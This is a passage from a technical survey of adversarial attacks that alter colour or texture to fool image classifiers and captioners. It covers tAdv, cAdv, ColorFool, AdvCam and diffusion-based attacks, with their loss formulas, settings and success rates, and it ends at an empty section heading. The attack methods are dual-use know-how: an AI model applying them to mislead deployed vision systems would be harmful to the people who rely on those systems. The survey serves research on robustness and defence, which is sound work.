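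Yeh, Tang and colleagues (2019) offer a further explanation in *Improving Style Transfer with Calibrated Metrics*. Bhattad and Forsyth also worked on that paper, so tAdv grew out of the group's own research on style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture. Suppose a filter that detects dots responds with (1, 1, 1, 1) at four positions in a picture evenly covered in faint dots, and with (2, 0, 0, 0) in a picture with a single strong dot. The filter's within-layer entry with itself is the sum of the squared responses, which is 4 for both pictures, so it does not distinguish them. If a filter in the next layer responds with 1 everywhere, the cross-layer entry is 4 for the first picture and 2 for the second. Yeh and colleagues argue more generally that features can be rescaled and their averages shifted without changing the within-layer loss, but not without changing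 the cross-layer loss. They treat the step from one layer to the next as linear, which is only approximately true.

Yeh and colleagues' experiments support the cross-layer loss less clearly than this argument would lead us to expect. They scored style transfer methods on how fully the style transferred and how well the objects survived, and calibrated both scores with more than 8,000 human choices. Other methods beat the plain cross-layer loss on both scores. One of the strongest was the old within-layer loss with a better optimiser, so much of the earlier trouble with that loss probably came from the optimisation rather than the statistics. But the within-layer methods varied more in how well they preserved the objects, and an attacker who needs every object to stay recognisable has good reason to avoid that variation. Bhattad and colleagues report that cross-layer matrices gave them more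 natural-looking adversarial images.

### The loss that tAdv minimises

The attack lowers a weighted sum of two losses by changing the pixels of the victim image, the photograph under attack:

$$L_{tAdv} = \alpha\, L_t(I_v, I_t) + \beta\, J_{adv}\big(F(I_v),\, t\big)$$

$I_v$ is the victim image and $I_t$ the image that supplies the texture. The adversarial loss $J_{adv}$, the victim model $F$ and the wrong label $t$ are as in cAdv. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each part counts. $L_t$ is the texture loss:

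$$L_t(I_v, I_t) = \sum_{(m,n)} \frac{1}{C^2} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\big\lVert G^{m,n}_{ij}(I_v) - G^{m,n}_{ij}(I_t) \big\rVert^2}{\mathrm{std}\big(G^{m,n}_{ij}(I_v)\big)}$$

The outer sum runs over pairs of adjacent layers, and $C$ is the number of filters in the later layer of each pair. Dividing by $C^2$ turns the sum over entries into roughly an average, so that a pair with more filters does not automatically count for more. The denominator is the standard deviation of the victim image's Gram matrix, presumably taken over all its entries, since a single entry has no standard deviation.

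If the small matrix above belongs to the victim image and the texture source's matrix has rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), two entries differ, by 1 and by 2, and the squared differences sum to 5. Dividing by $C^2 = 4$ gives 1.25. The victim matrix's entries 1, 2, 1 and 3 have a standard deviation of about 0.83, and dividing 1.25 by this gives a texture loss of about 1.5.

Bhattad and colleagues included the standard deviation to keep the program from changing the picture too much and giving it an artistic look, but they don't explain how it does this. Dividing by it does make layer pairs with very strong responses dominate the loss less than they otherwise would. If every entry in both matrices were ten times as large, the squared differences would be a hundred times as large, but the standard deviation would also be ten times as large, so the loss would grow only tenfold.

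To get the gradient with respect to the pixels, the texture loss is backpropagated through VGG19 and the adversarial loss through the victim model, which may be a different network. Bhattad and colleagues found that $\alpha$ between 150 and 1,000 and $\beta$ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$ worked well, and they made sure that most of the gradient came from the texture loss. They describe the adversarial loss as helping the optimisation change the label before the picture looks stylised.

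### Choosing the source of the texture

The attacker can take the texture from any image, and Bhattad and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one. An image picked at random from the whole collection misled the classifier, but the changes were obvious. A random image of the target class gave less noticeable changes. The best results came from the victim image's nearest neighbour in the target class, the image whose features in a network are most similar to its own. In their pictures of beacons misclassified as nautiluses, the first two choices produced more artefacts as $\alpha$ rose, while the pictures made with the nearest neighbour looked like photographs.

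A texture from an unrelated class, such as a brick wall, does not in itself make a lighthouse look more like a nautilus to the classifier. Most of the optimisation then goes into a change that need not help, and the adversarial loss has to produce the wrong label despite its small weight. If the texture comes from a nautilus, reducing the texture loss also tends to move the image towards the wrong label. The nearest nautilus image requires the least change. For a white lighthouse by the sea, it might be a pale shell against blue water. In the small example, a nautilus with the matrix (1, 2) and (1, 4) would have differed in only one entry, by 1, and the texture loss would have started at about 0.3 instead of 1.5.

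Research on style transfer supports this explanation. Yeh and colleagues tried 50 style images and found that the choice of style strongly affected the result with every method they tested. They also found that the style transferred better when the two pictures already had similar average feature values. Choosing a source by nearest neighbour therefore leaves less for the optimisation to do. However, the attacker needs a collection of labelled photographs of the target class, and if none resembles the victim image, even the nearest may leave visible marks.

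### Stopping before the photograph turns into a painting

Ordinary style transfer has a third ingredient, the content loss. It sums the squared differences between the features of the new picture and those of the original photograph at each position, so it records layout. In Yeh and colleagues' experiments, most methods started from random noise, and without a content loss nothing would have steered the result towards any particular object. Yeh and Tang left it out when they wanted only texture.

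tAdv has no content loss either, but it starts from the victim image, which already shows the lighthouse. Nothing in the formula keeps it there. The photograph that supplies the texture has a texture loss of zero by definition, and if it shows a nautilus, the classifier will probably call it one, so the adversarial loss is low as well. A search that ran for long enough could, as far as the formula is concerned, replace the lighthouse with that photograph or with a scrambled version of it. The lighthouse survives because the search starts close to it and soon stops.

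Bhattad and colleagues use L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates how the slope of the loss is changing from the last few gradients and uses this estimate to choose the next step. One version of the attack stops after a single round of 14 small steps, whether or not the classifier has changed its answer. The other runs up to three such rounds, stopping early if the classifier's confidence in the target label exceeds 0.9 at the end of a round. In a variant's name, the superscript is the number of rounds and the subscript is the texture weight $\alpha$, so tAdv$^{1}_{250}$ means one round with $\alpha = 250$. Unless Bhattad and colleagues say otherwise, their published figures are for this variant with $\beta = 10^{-3}$.

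Bhattad and colleagues describe the attack as sensitive and warn that without careful control it turns pictures into artistic images. Fixing the number of steps is a crude safeguard, since 14 steps can change one photograph far more than another, depending on how much the textures differ at the start. Using a nearest-neighbour image as the texture source reduces this problem because the textures are more alike to begin with.

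### How often it succeeds, and what the two weights contribute

On the three classifiers from the cAdv tests, Bhattad and colleagues report targeted white-box success rates between 97.99% and 99.83% for tAdv. A separate comparison in the same study gives 99.00% to 100%. Most of these rates are close to those of cAdv, although one round of tAdv stops after 14 steps, even if the attack has not yet succeeded. The network that measures the texture can differ from the one being attacked, since VGG19 measured the texture throughout and the attack also worked on the other two classifiers.

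Bhattad and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to find out what each loss contributes. With $\beta = 0$ there is no adversarial loss, so the program receives no gradient from the classifier. It only moves the texture of the victim image towards that of the source, and the attack succeeds if the classifier then happens to give the target label. At $\alpha = 250$ this happened in 25% of cases, far more than expected by chance with a thousand classes. At $\alpha = 500$ the reported rate is 99.61%.

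If the second figure is reliable, it is the most striking result for tAdv. It would mean that an attacker with no access to the victim model could choose its output almost every time, using only a suitable photograph and a public copy of VGG19. There are two reasons to treat this figure with caution.

The results for $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 10^{-4}$ are identical at $\alpha = 500$, 750 and 1,000. Adding even a weak adversarial loss changes the gradient at every step, so at least a few photographs near the boundary between two labels should end up on the other side. The added term may have been too weak to change any outcome at these settings, a row may have been copied by mistake, or both rows may have come from the same runs. The published numbers are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

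The second reason comes from the formula, in which $\alpha$ multiplies the entire loss when $\beta$ is zero. Doubling $\alpha$ then doubles the gradient everywhere but leaves the minimum where it was. An optimiser that always took steps proportional to the gradient would move further in 14 steps, but L-BFGS largely compensates for the change of scale by estimating how the gradient changes. The rise from 25% to 99.61% is therefore hard to attribute to texture itself. It might instead come from a detail of the program, such as the size of the first step or a rule that ends the search when the gradient is small.

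The evidence for the usual setting, $\alpha = 250$, is stronger. Texture transfer alone changed a quarter of the labels as intended, and adding an adversarial loss weighted at $10^{-3}$ raised the success rate to nearly 100%. The classifier's gradient evidently accounts for much of this success, even though Bhattad and colleagues kept it smaller than the gradient from the texture loss.

### Fine, structured changes

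Bhattad and colleagues describe tAdv's perturbations as high-frequency but structured, whereas cAdv's are smooth shifts of colour. tAdv's perturbations form patterns rather than the noise of conventional attacks, as one would expect from a loss that rewards particular combinations of features wherever they occur.

tAdv's changes are fine, so they are harder to notice on busy surfaces such as weathered stone than in a clear sky. For the same reason, smoothing could weaken them more easily than it could weaken a broad shift of colour.

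tAdv can change colour as well as texture. Its formula doesn't fix the lightness or colour of any pixel, and the filters in VGG19's first layers respond to both colours and edges. Matching the statistics of those responses can therefore tint the lighthouse as well as streak it.

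## How do other attacks choose colours and textures?

cAdv relies on a colourisation network to keep its new colours plausible, and tAdv relies on stopping early. Other attacks replace these safeguards with a fixed rule, a numerical limit, a map of the objects in the picture or a generative model. The attacks differ in what they vary, in what keeps the content recognisable, and in whether the attacker needs gradients from the victim model. The success rates from 2018 to 2022 mostly come from convolutional classifiers of that period. They help to compare the methods with one another, but they do not predict how a current model would fare.

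### One colour change for the whole picture

The simplest of these attacks has only two numbers to choose. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, convert a picture to the HSV colour space. It describes each pixel by its hue (the position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue numbers). The attack adds one number to every hue and another to every saturation, and it leaves the value alone:

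$$x_H^* = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x_S^* = \mathrm{clip}(x_S + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1), \qquad x_V^* = x_V$$

Hue is circular, so a hue of 0.9 shifted by 0.3 becomes 0.2. Saturation has a minimum and a maximum, so the clip function keeps it between 0 and 1.

The attacker finds the hue and saturation shifts by trial and error. A program tries random hue shifts on the original picture, one at a time, until the classifier's label changes or 1,000 tries have failed. The first try leaves the saturation unchanged, and the permitted saturation shift then grows slowly, reaching 0.1 in either direction after 100 failures. This search needs the classifier's labels but not its gradients. Hosseini and Poovendran tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, where it cut the accuracy of a VGG16 network from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of the pictures, the first random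 hue was enough.

An attacker who can adjust only two numbers, the shifts in hue and saturation, has little control over which wrong label the classifier gives. Hosseini and Poovendran's targeted attack succeeded 35.4% of the time, so an average photograph could be pushed to about three of the nine wrong labels. The success rate should be much lower on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. Even if these shifts could push a photograph to ten different wrong labels, the attack would reach a randomly chosen one only about 1% of the time. cAdv, which can adjust far more numbers, reached the chosen label almost every time.

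Hosseini and Poovendran justify the attack by the shape bias of human vision, the tendency of people to name things by shape more than by colour. They treat the value as the part of the picture that carries the shape. But value is not the same as lightness. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, while their lightness in CIELAB is about 97 and 32. A hue shift of 0.5 swaps the two colours, so a sign with yellow letters on a blue background becomes one with dark letters on a light background. The letters are still legible, but the black-and-white version of the picture changes, which cAdv largely avoids. There is also no limit on the hue, so faces can turn green. (*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing such pictures on people, calls this attack SemAdv. It has nothing to do with SemanticAdv, which edits the attributes of faces.)

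Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, also apply one rule to the whole picture, but their rule depends on each pixel's colour. Their attack, ReColorAdv, replaces every colour $c$ with $f(c)$, so pixels of the same colour receive the same new colour wherever they are. The HSV shift is a very simple function of this kind.

To make $f$ adjustable, the program lays a grid of points through the CIELUV colour space, which separates lightness from colour much as CIELAB does. It stores a new colour for each grid point and calculates the colours in between from the eight surrounding points. The grid has 16 × 32 × 32 points with three numbers each, or 49,152 adjustable numbers. That is sixteen times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture contains. Using a single function is therefore not much of a restriction on such a small photograph, where few pixels may share exactly the same colour.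 The real restrictions are a limit on how far any colour can move and a penalty when neighbouring colours move differently:

$$\min_f\; L_{adv}(f, x) + \lambda \sum_{g} \sum_{g' \in N(g)} \big\lVert (f(g) - g) - (f(g') - g') \big\rVert_2$$

Here $g$ is a grid point, $N(g)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. If the attack moves one shade of green towards yellow, it incurs a penalty unless it moves similar shades in about the same way. With a finer grid along the lightness axis, the attack sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and its dark parts purple.

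No colour may move more than 0.06 along any axis, where each axis has length 1. For lightness, this is 6 units out of 100. Laidlaw and Feizi give the corresponding limit for the two colour axes as 3 units, but their scaling formula gives 12, so the attack may allow larger colour shifts than they intended.

ReColorAdv uses the victim's gradients for 300 steps and accepts any wrong label. It reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 3.0%. A version that worked on red, green and blue values was slightly weaker, reducing accuracy to 5.9%, and left bright green marks on one example picture.

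Zhao, Liu and Larson's Adversarial Color Enhancement (ACE) adjusts far fewer parameters. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) describes it as a piecewise-linear filter, like the "curves" tool in photo-editing software. The filter divides the range of input values into $K$ equal pieces, and each parameter sets how much the output rises over one piece. With $K = 4$, four rises of 0.25 leave the image unchanged. Rises of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20 turn an input of 0.25 into 0.35, 0.50 into 0.60 and 0.75 into 0.80, which brightens the darker tones most. The attack minimises an adversarial loss plus a penalty on each parameter's distance from $1/K$, the value that leaves the image unchanged.

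*Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports white-box success rates of 99.7% for ACE and 100% for cAdv against VGG-19 on 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs. Both attacks only had to produce any wrong label, and for that easier task ACE's few curves were practically as effective as cAdv's colourisation network.

*ALA* (2022) uses similar filters to adjust the lightness curve, whereas cAdv leaves lightness unchanged. One of these filters is monotonic, so it never makes a pixel darker than one that started out darker. As a different safeguard, *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) replaces the norm in Carlini and Wagner's objective with CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look to a person. *RetouchUAA* (2023) optimises a sequence of retouching operations separately for different areas of the picture.

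### Different colours for different objects

A colour change that looks natural on a curtain can look wrong on skin. cAdv uses the colourisation network's uncertainty to estimate which colours are safe to change. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2020) uses the identity of the object instead. It runs a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a type of region, and treats people, vegetation, sky and water as sensitive. The network was trained on ADE20K, a collection of scenes labelled with 150 types of region.

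ColorFool works in CIELAB and keeps the lightness fixed. For each region it draws one random offset for $a$ and one for $b$, written $N^a$ and $N^b$, and on trial $n$ of at most $N$ it changes every pixel in the region as follows:

$$(L,\, a,\, b) \;\to\; \Big(L,\; a + \tfrac{n}{N}N^a,\; b + \tfrac{n}{N}N^b\Big)$$

The fraction $n/N$ keeps the first changes small. The offset for people is zero. Vegetation must stay between green and yellow, and sky and water between green and blue. Everything else can take any colour. If the pixels of a lawn have $a$ values from −40 to −10 and $b$ values from 10 to 35, the attack can shift $a$ by anything from −88 to +10 and $b$ by anything from −10 to +92. Larger shifts would move some pixels outside the permitted range.

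Like the HSV-shift attack, ColorFool repeats random trials until the label changes, without using gradients. On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, it misled a ResNet-50 91.7% of the time. A version without the region rules reached 94.8%, so protecting the sensitive regions lowered the success rate by only about three percentage points. The HSV-shift attack reached 88.9% in the same test.

How well the rules work depends on the segmentation and the list of regions. Bananas aren't on the list, so the attack can turn them blue. The sky rule also doesn't account for sunsets. An orange sky has positive $a$ and $b$ values, for which the formula permits only negative offsets, and these push the sky towards blue.

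Yuan and colleagues object that such a list depends on its makers' intuition, and they replace it with data. From ADE20K they collected 20 typical colour distributions for each of 150 types of region. Their attack, Natural Color Fool, segments the photograph, draws one distribution at random for each region in it, and combines them in proportion to the regions' areas. It then changes the photograph's colours so that their average and spread match those of the combination:

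$$x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H, \qquad T\,\Sigma_x T^\top = \Sigma_H$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\Sigma_x$ are the mean and covariance of the photograph's colours, $\mu_H$ and $\Sigma_H$ are those of the target, and $T$ is a 3 by 3 matrix. With only the $b$ channel, $T$ would be the target's standard deviation divided by the photograph's. If the photograph has mean 10 and standard deviation 5, and the target has mean −20 and standard deviation 10, then $T$ is 2, and a pixel with $b = 15$ moves to $2 \times (15 - 10) - 20 = -10$.

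The formula uses the same matrix for the entire picture, so the distribution drawn for the sky influences the overall palette, but the attack cannot change the sky and the trees separately. The result has the average and spread of a mixture of realistic colours, but individual objects may still get unrealistic colours. Since $T$ acts on all three channels, it can also change the lightness.

The attacker does not need gradients from the victim model. The program draws 50 random combinations, keeps the one that misleads a substitute model most, and fine-tunes the matrix $T$ with 15 gradient steps on the substitute, changing no entry by more than 0.2. It repeats this process ten times and keeps the best result. Pictures made against a ResNet-18 misled VGG-19 72.1% of the time, compared with 40.8% for cAdv and 46.9% for the HSV-shift attack. All three figures include ordinary mistakes, since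 VGG-19 misclassified 11.4% of the unaltered photographs.

Another experiment by Yuan and colleagues indicates that this advantage comes more from starting with a large but plausible change of palette than from the gradient steps. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, the full attack misled VGG-19 in 57.7% of cases. The rate fell to 42.2% without the fine-tuning and the repeats, and to 18.6% when the attack kept both but started its search from the original colours instead of using the colour library.

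### Style attacks that protect the content

Unlike tAdv, the camouflage attack AdvCam can include a content loss. Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, designed it for objects in the physical world, where a camera would miss faint changes. One of their examples makes a stop sign look stained or snow-covered. The attack minimises

$$L = L_s + L_c + L_m + \lambda L_{adv}$$

The style loss $L_s$ compares Gram matrices computed within each convolutional layer, whereas tAdv uses matrices that link two layers. The content loss $L_c$ comes from ordinary style transfer and is computed on the features of deeper layers. The smoothness loss $L_m$ penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

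AdvCam also has a mask that confines the attack to an area the attacker chooses. After every step, the program restores the original pixels outside this area, which protects them completely. A content loss gives weaker protection because it is only one term in a sum and can stay high while the other terms fall. Duan and colleagues therefore treat the content loss as optional for a small area with no particular content, and recommend it when the area covers part of an object.

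tAdv works best with a texture from the target class, whereas an AdvCam attacker chooses a style that suits the scene, such as stains on a traffic sign. When that style doesn't resemble the target class, the adversarial loss must contribute more to fooling the classifier. Duan and colleagues start the weight on this loss at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and raise it in steps of 1,000, up to 10,000, until the attack succeeds.

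For physical objects, they also apply random rotations, changes of size, colour shifts and backgrounds during the optimisation, and minimise the adversarial loss for the worst case. They print the result, place it on the object and photograph it again with a phone. The gradients come from one VGG-19 network and the victim is another that they trained separately, so the attacker has access to a similar model but not to the victim. In tests on ImageNet photographs, they got a backpack classified as a "tank" and a poncho as a "traffic light". These attacks succeeded whether the altered area was at the centre of the object or away from it.

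Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, change the features inside a network and then turn the result back into a picture. The first layers of VGG-19 act as an encoder, which converts the photograph into feature maps. Xu and colleagues define style as the mean and the spread of each map. For a map $B$ with mean $\mu$, the attack computes

$$B' = e^{\tau^\sigma}(B - \mu) + e^{\tau^\mu}\mu$$

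and adjusts $\tau^\sigma$ and $\tau^\mu$ for each map. In untargeted attacks, the limit on both is $\ln 1.5$, so the spread and the mean can grow or shrink by a factor of at most 1.5. A map with the responses (1, 2, 3) and an unchanged mean could become (0.5, 2, 3.5). The strongest response is still in the same place, and the differences keep their proportions.

A second network, the decoder, turns the altered features into a picture. Xu and colleagues trained it on pairs of photographs from the same class, such as two cats, to combine the layout of one with the style of the other. They assume that whatever differs within a class is style, which is a loose definition because two cats also differ in pose and background.

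This attack's content loss has a different purpose from AdvCam's. It compares the features that the attack specified with those that the encoder extracts from the decoded picture. A low loss means that the decoder carried out the change accurately, not that the picture is close to the original photograph. The picture resembles the original because the attack keeps the pattern of each map and limits the two factors, neither of which tAdv does.

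Xu and colleagues criticise the attacks of Bhattad and colleagues for having no limit that prevents unrealistic pictures. Their own limit is easier to state, but a change by a factor of 1.5 might be invisible in one feature map and obvious in another. Their attack reached 100% success on an ordinary ResNet-50 when it used the model's gradients. The decoder itself does not seem to mislead the models, since one ImageNet classifier had an accuracy of 61.25% on original photographs and 64.68% on photographs that had gone through the decoder without an attack.

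### Generating the whole picture

Since about 2023, attackers have increasingly used diffusion models to keep their pictures plausible. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It generates a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little at each step, guided by a class name or text prompt that specifies the subject. It can therefore supply everything in the picture, rather than only the colours of an existing photograph, as a colourisation network does.

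The attack AdvDiff, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds the victim's gradient to each of these steps. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, give its formula, which is equivalent to moving the unfinished picture $x_t$ in the direction

$$-\frac{1}{\beta(t)}\big[\epsilon(x_t) + \omega\, v_y\big] + s\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(\tilde{y} \mid x_t)$$

Here $\epsilon(x_t)$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the picture, and $\beta(t)$ is the scale of the noise at step $t$. The correction $v_y$ steers the picture towards the true class $y$, such as "shark". The last term pushes the victim model towards the wrong label $\tilde{y}$, and $\omega$ and $s$ set how strong these two effects are.

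Collins and colleagues found that this often leads back to an ordinary adversarial example. The pictures with and without the victim's gradient are almost the same, and only a faint perturbation separates them. They wanted errors more like those that classifiers make on unaltered photographs, which often come from misleading context. A classifier that associates sharks with the sea, for example, may fail on a shark lying on sand. Their own attack, NatADiff, therefore replaces part of the steering towards the true class with steering towards pictures that combine both classes:

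$$-\frac{1}{\beta(t)}\big[\epsilon(x_t) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_y + \mu\rho\, v_{y \cap \tilde{y}}\big] + s\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(\tilde{y} \mid x_t)$$

With $\mu = 0$, only the true class guides the picture, and as $\mu$ rises, more features of the wrong class appear. The program also runs the victim model on several transformed copies of the estimated final picture and averages its outputs, because faint perturbations rarely survive such transformations. Collins and colleagues report white-box success rates similar to those of the best existing attacks and better transfer to other models. However, a person may also hesitate over the label of a picture that deliberately contains features of two classes.

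Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, keep a particular subject fixed, such as one long-eared corgi. They describe an attack as drawing a picture from the product of two probability distributions:

$$p_{adv}(x) \;\propto\; p_{vic}(x \mid t)\; p_{dis}(x \mid C)$$

The first distribution gives higher probability to pictures that the victim model assigns to the wrong label $t$, and the second to pictures of the subject $C$. If $C is a single photograph and $p_{dis}$ is a Gaussian centred on it, the negative logarithm of the product is, apart from a constant, a squared distance plus a weighted adversarial loss. Szegedy and colleagues minimised this sum in early work on adversarial examples. The concept-based attack replaces the Gaussian with a diffusion model trained to generate pictures of the corgi.

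A few photographs of the dog, mostly with similar backgrounds, would give the attack little variety. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues therefore fit the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to them and use the language model GPT-4o to write prompts that put the dog in new places and poses. This lets the attack, which is white-box and targeted, vary the pose, viewpoint and background as well as the colour and texture. The program generates several candidates and keeps the one for which the victim ranks the target label highest. One version of the rule breaks ties by choosing the candidate with the lowest target probability, because a very high probability might mean that the picture no longer shows the dog.

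The concept-based attack has higher reported success rates than the same kind of attack on a single photograph, but the two tasks are not equally hard. An attack on a photograph must find an image close to the original that causes an error, while the concept-based attack needs only one suitable picture among all the possible pictures of the dog. It would suit an attacker who can choose which picture to submit, but not one who has to alter an existing image.

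Generative networks can also help an attacker who stays close to the original. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers and rebuilds it from that list. The attacker sees only the victim's labels. To find a promising direction, the program makes small random changes to the compressed list, checks which of them lead to a wrong label, and averages the changes, with a minus sign for those that fail. The final picture is

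$$x' = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s)$$

where $x_0$ is the original, $z_s$ is its compressed version, $z$ is the altered version, and $G$ rebuilds a picture from either. If $z$ equals $z_s$, the two rebuilt pictures cancel and the original comes back exactly. cAdv has no such property.

Khine and colleagues search for the smallest change to the compressed list that alters the label. With 5,000 queries, they report that the altered image has a structural similarity to the original above 0.99, where 1 means identical. Their attack uses a generative network to make small changes, unlike the diffusion attacks, which use one to make large changes plausible.

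### The constraints side by side

Among the attacks that use no gradients, the HSV-shift attack and ColorFool have very few numbers to choose, and the latent-chord attack of Khine and colleagues uses thousands of queries instead. The diffusion attacks keep only the class or subject of the original photograph.

| Attack | What it varies | What holds the content fixed | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
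| cAdv | Colour hints and mask | Fixed lightness, colourisation network, true-colour hints | Victim's |
| HSV-shift | One hue shift and one saturation shift | Fixed HSV value | None |
| ReColorAdv | One function from old to new colours | Limit on each colour's movement, smoothness penalty | Victim's |
| ACE | A few points on colour curves | Penalty for departing from the original curves | Victim's |
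| ColorFool | One colour offset per region | Fixed lightness, rules for people, vegetation, sky and water | None |
| Natural Color Fool | Overall palette, including lightness | Colour statistics of real scenes, limit on fine-tuning | Substitute's |
| tAdv | Pixels, towards another picture's texture | Start from the original, early stopping | Victim's |
| AdvCam | Pixels in a chosen area, towards a chosen style | Mask, optional content loss | Separately trained copy's |
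| Feature-space style attack | Mean and spread of feature maps | Pattern of each map, limit on both factors, decoder | Victim's |
| AdvDiff | Whole picture | Class that steers the diffusion model | Victim's |
| NatADiff | Whole picture, with features of the wrong class | Partial steering towards the true class | Victim's |
| Concept-based attack | Pose, viewpoint, background, colour and texture | Diffusion model fitted to one subject | Victim's |
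| Latent-chord attack | Compressed version of the picture | Original pixels, smallest sufficient change | None |

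## Can a change of colour or texture alter an image caption?

Because a captioner computes each word's probability from the picture and the words so far, its probability for a whole caption $S_1, \dots, S_N$, given a picture $I$, is a product:

$$P(S \mid I) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(S_t \mid I,\, S_1, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

Treating every possible caption as a separate class is impractical for an attacker, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ ten-word sequences, compared with 1,000 classes in ImageNet. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, add that differently worded captions can mean the same thing. "A dog on a sofa" and "a dog lying on a couch" should not count as different answers.

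The dependence between words also makes it hard to change one word without changing the others. Suppose a captioner describes a photograph as "a man holding a tennis racquet". If an attack changes "man" to "dog", the captioner computes the next word given "a dog", and "holding" becomes much less likely than "running". To get "a dog holding a tennis racquet", the attacker has to overcome both what the captioner has learned about language and what it extracts from the picture. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also describes captioners as harder to attack than a visual model alone because of this dependence.

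That is true for an attacker who wants a particular sentence, but if any wrong caption will do, the length of the output helps the attacker. *VALD* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks, points out that a caption requires the model to recognise objects, their attributes, their positions and the scene, so even a slight disturbance tends to show up somewhere in the sentence.

Recolouring an image can change its caption without causing an error. If an attack turns a red umbrella green, "umbrella" is still the right label, but "a woman with a red umbrella" is no longer a correct caption. A captioner that now writes "green umbrella" is describing the altered image accurately.

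The earliest attacks on captioners kept the pixel changes small. Chen and colleagues searched for a perturbation with a small $L_2$ norm that made the captioner Show-and-Tell give one photograph the caption of another, and they succeeded 95.8% of the time. *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) also penalised the $L_2$ norm, but fixed only the words at chosen positions and let the captioner fill in the rest.

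### Changing one word of a caption

Bhattad and colleagues replaced the small perturbation with their colour and texture attacks. Their captioning loss adds up the adversarial loss over the positions in the sentence:

$$L_{capt} = \sum_{w} J_{adv}\big((F(I_v))_w,\, t_w\big)$$

$F$ is now the captioner and $I_v$ the victim image. $(F(I_v))_w$ is the captioner's probability distribution over its vocabulary at position $w$, and $t_w$ is the word the attacker wants there. The loss sums the negative logarithm of the target word's probability over all positions. If the captioner computes each probability given the earlier words of the target caption, this sum equals the negative logarithm of the product at the start of this section. Chen and colleagues had already tried this loss, so the new part is the method used to lower it.

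For example, an attack might aim to make a captioner describe a photograph of a surfer as "a dog riding a wave". If the captioner gives "dog" a probability of 0.001, "riding" (after "a dog") 0.3, and each of the other three words 0.8, then "dog" contributes 6.9 to the loss, "riding" 1.2, and the other three words about 0.7 in total. The search therefore mostly tries to raise the probabilities of "dog" and "riding". The other terms are small, but they grow if a change of colour makes one of those words less likely, which helps keep those words in the caption.

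Bhattad and colleagues attacked a convolutional captioner that Aneja and colleagues introduced in 2018, using randomly selected photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with about five human-written captions each. Most captioners of the time used an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word. Bhattad and colleagues preferred the convolutional model because it avoids two known weaknesses of LSTMs: overconfident predictions and gradients that shrink towards zero as they pass back through many steps. But an attack also requires usable gradients, so this captioner may have been easier to attack than a recurrent one, for which they report no results.

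For cAdv, which adjusts the colour hints given to a colourisation network, Bhattad and colleagues started with the true colour of every pixel instead of 50 hints. The network's first picture is then almost identical to the original, so the captioner should describe it much as before. However, a full set of hints may weaken the safeguard that keeps cAdv's colours plausible, which is the network's learned knowledge of natural colours. Zhang and colleagues trained the network to copy its hints when it has them all, so a changed hint might pass almost directly into the picture with little correction. Against classifiers, even 500 hints often led to unrealistic pictures. Bhattad and colleagues report no visible artefacts in the captioning examples, but they do not explain why the larger number of hints did not produce them.

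To attack captioners, tAdv adds the captioning loss to the texture loss. It takes the texture from the ImageNet photograph of the target class that is most similar to the victim image, so the target word must correspond to an ImageNet class. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog but no general class "dog", so the attacker has to decide which breeds to search. Verbs and numbers, such as "holding" or "two", have no ImageNet class. The method as described is therefore suited to replacing one object with another in the caption.

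Both searches stop when the captioner produces the target caption and the caption stays the same from one step to the next. In the main example, the second word of the caption changes to "dog" and the other words stay the same. Other examples also use "bird" as the new word. An attack can also change two neighbouring words. In one example, cAdv changes "stop sign" to "cat sitting", and tAdv changes it to "umbrella is".

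The captioner's attention mechanism gives each region of the picture a weight for each word of the caption. Bhattad and colleagues display these weights as a mask over the photograph. When the attack changes the second word, the mask for that word changes too, so the attack affects which parts of the picture the captioner uses as well as its final choice of word. The mask doesn't show what in those parts led the captioner to describe a dog.

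Bhattad and colleagues consider changing a single word harder than the earlier attacks on whole captions. This is only partly convincing, because their target is also a complete caption and differs from the original in only one word, so most of the loss is already low at the start. However, Chen and colleagues took their targets from captions that the captioner had generated for other photographs. A caption about a dog riding a wave is more unusual, so it may be harder to make the captioner produce it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the word. "Dog" and "bird" are both object categories in MSCOCO, so the captioner was trained on many examples of each.

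Bhattad and colleagues call the captioning experiment a proof of concept and give no success rate, so it is unknown how often the attack works. Their test with human viewers used photographs from ten ImageNet classes and does not cover the captioning pictures. The examples show that changing the colour or texture can replace a chosen word in a caption, at least for some photographs and this captioner.

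### Colour attacks on newer captioners

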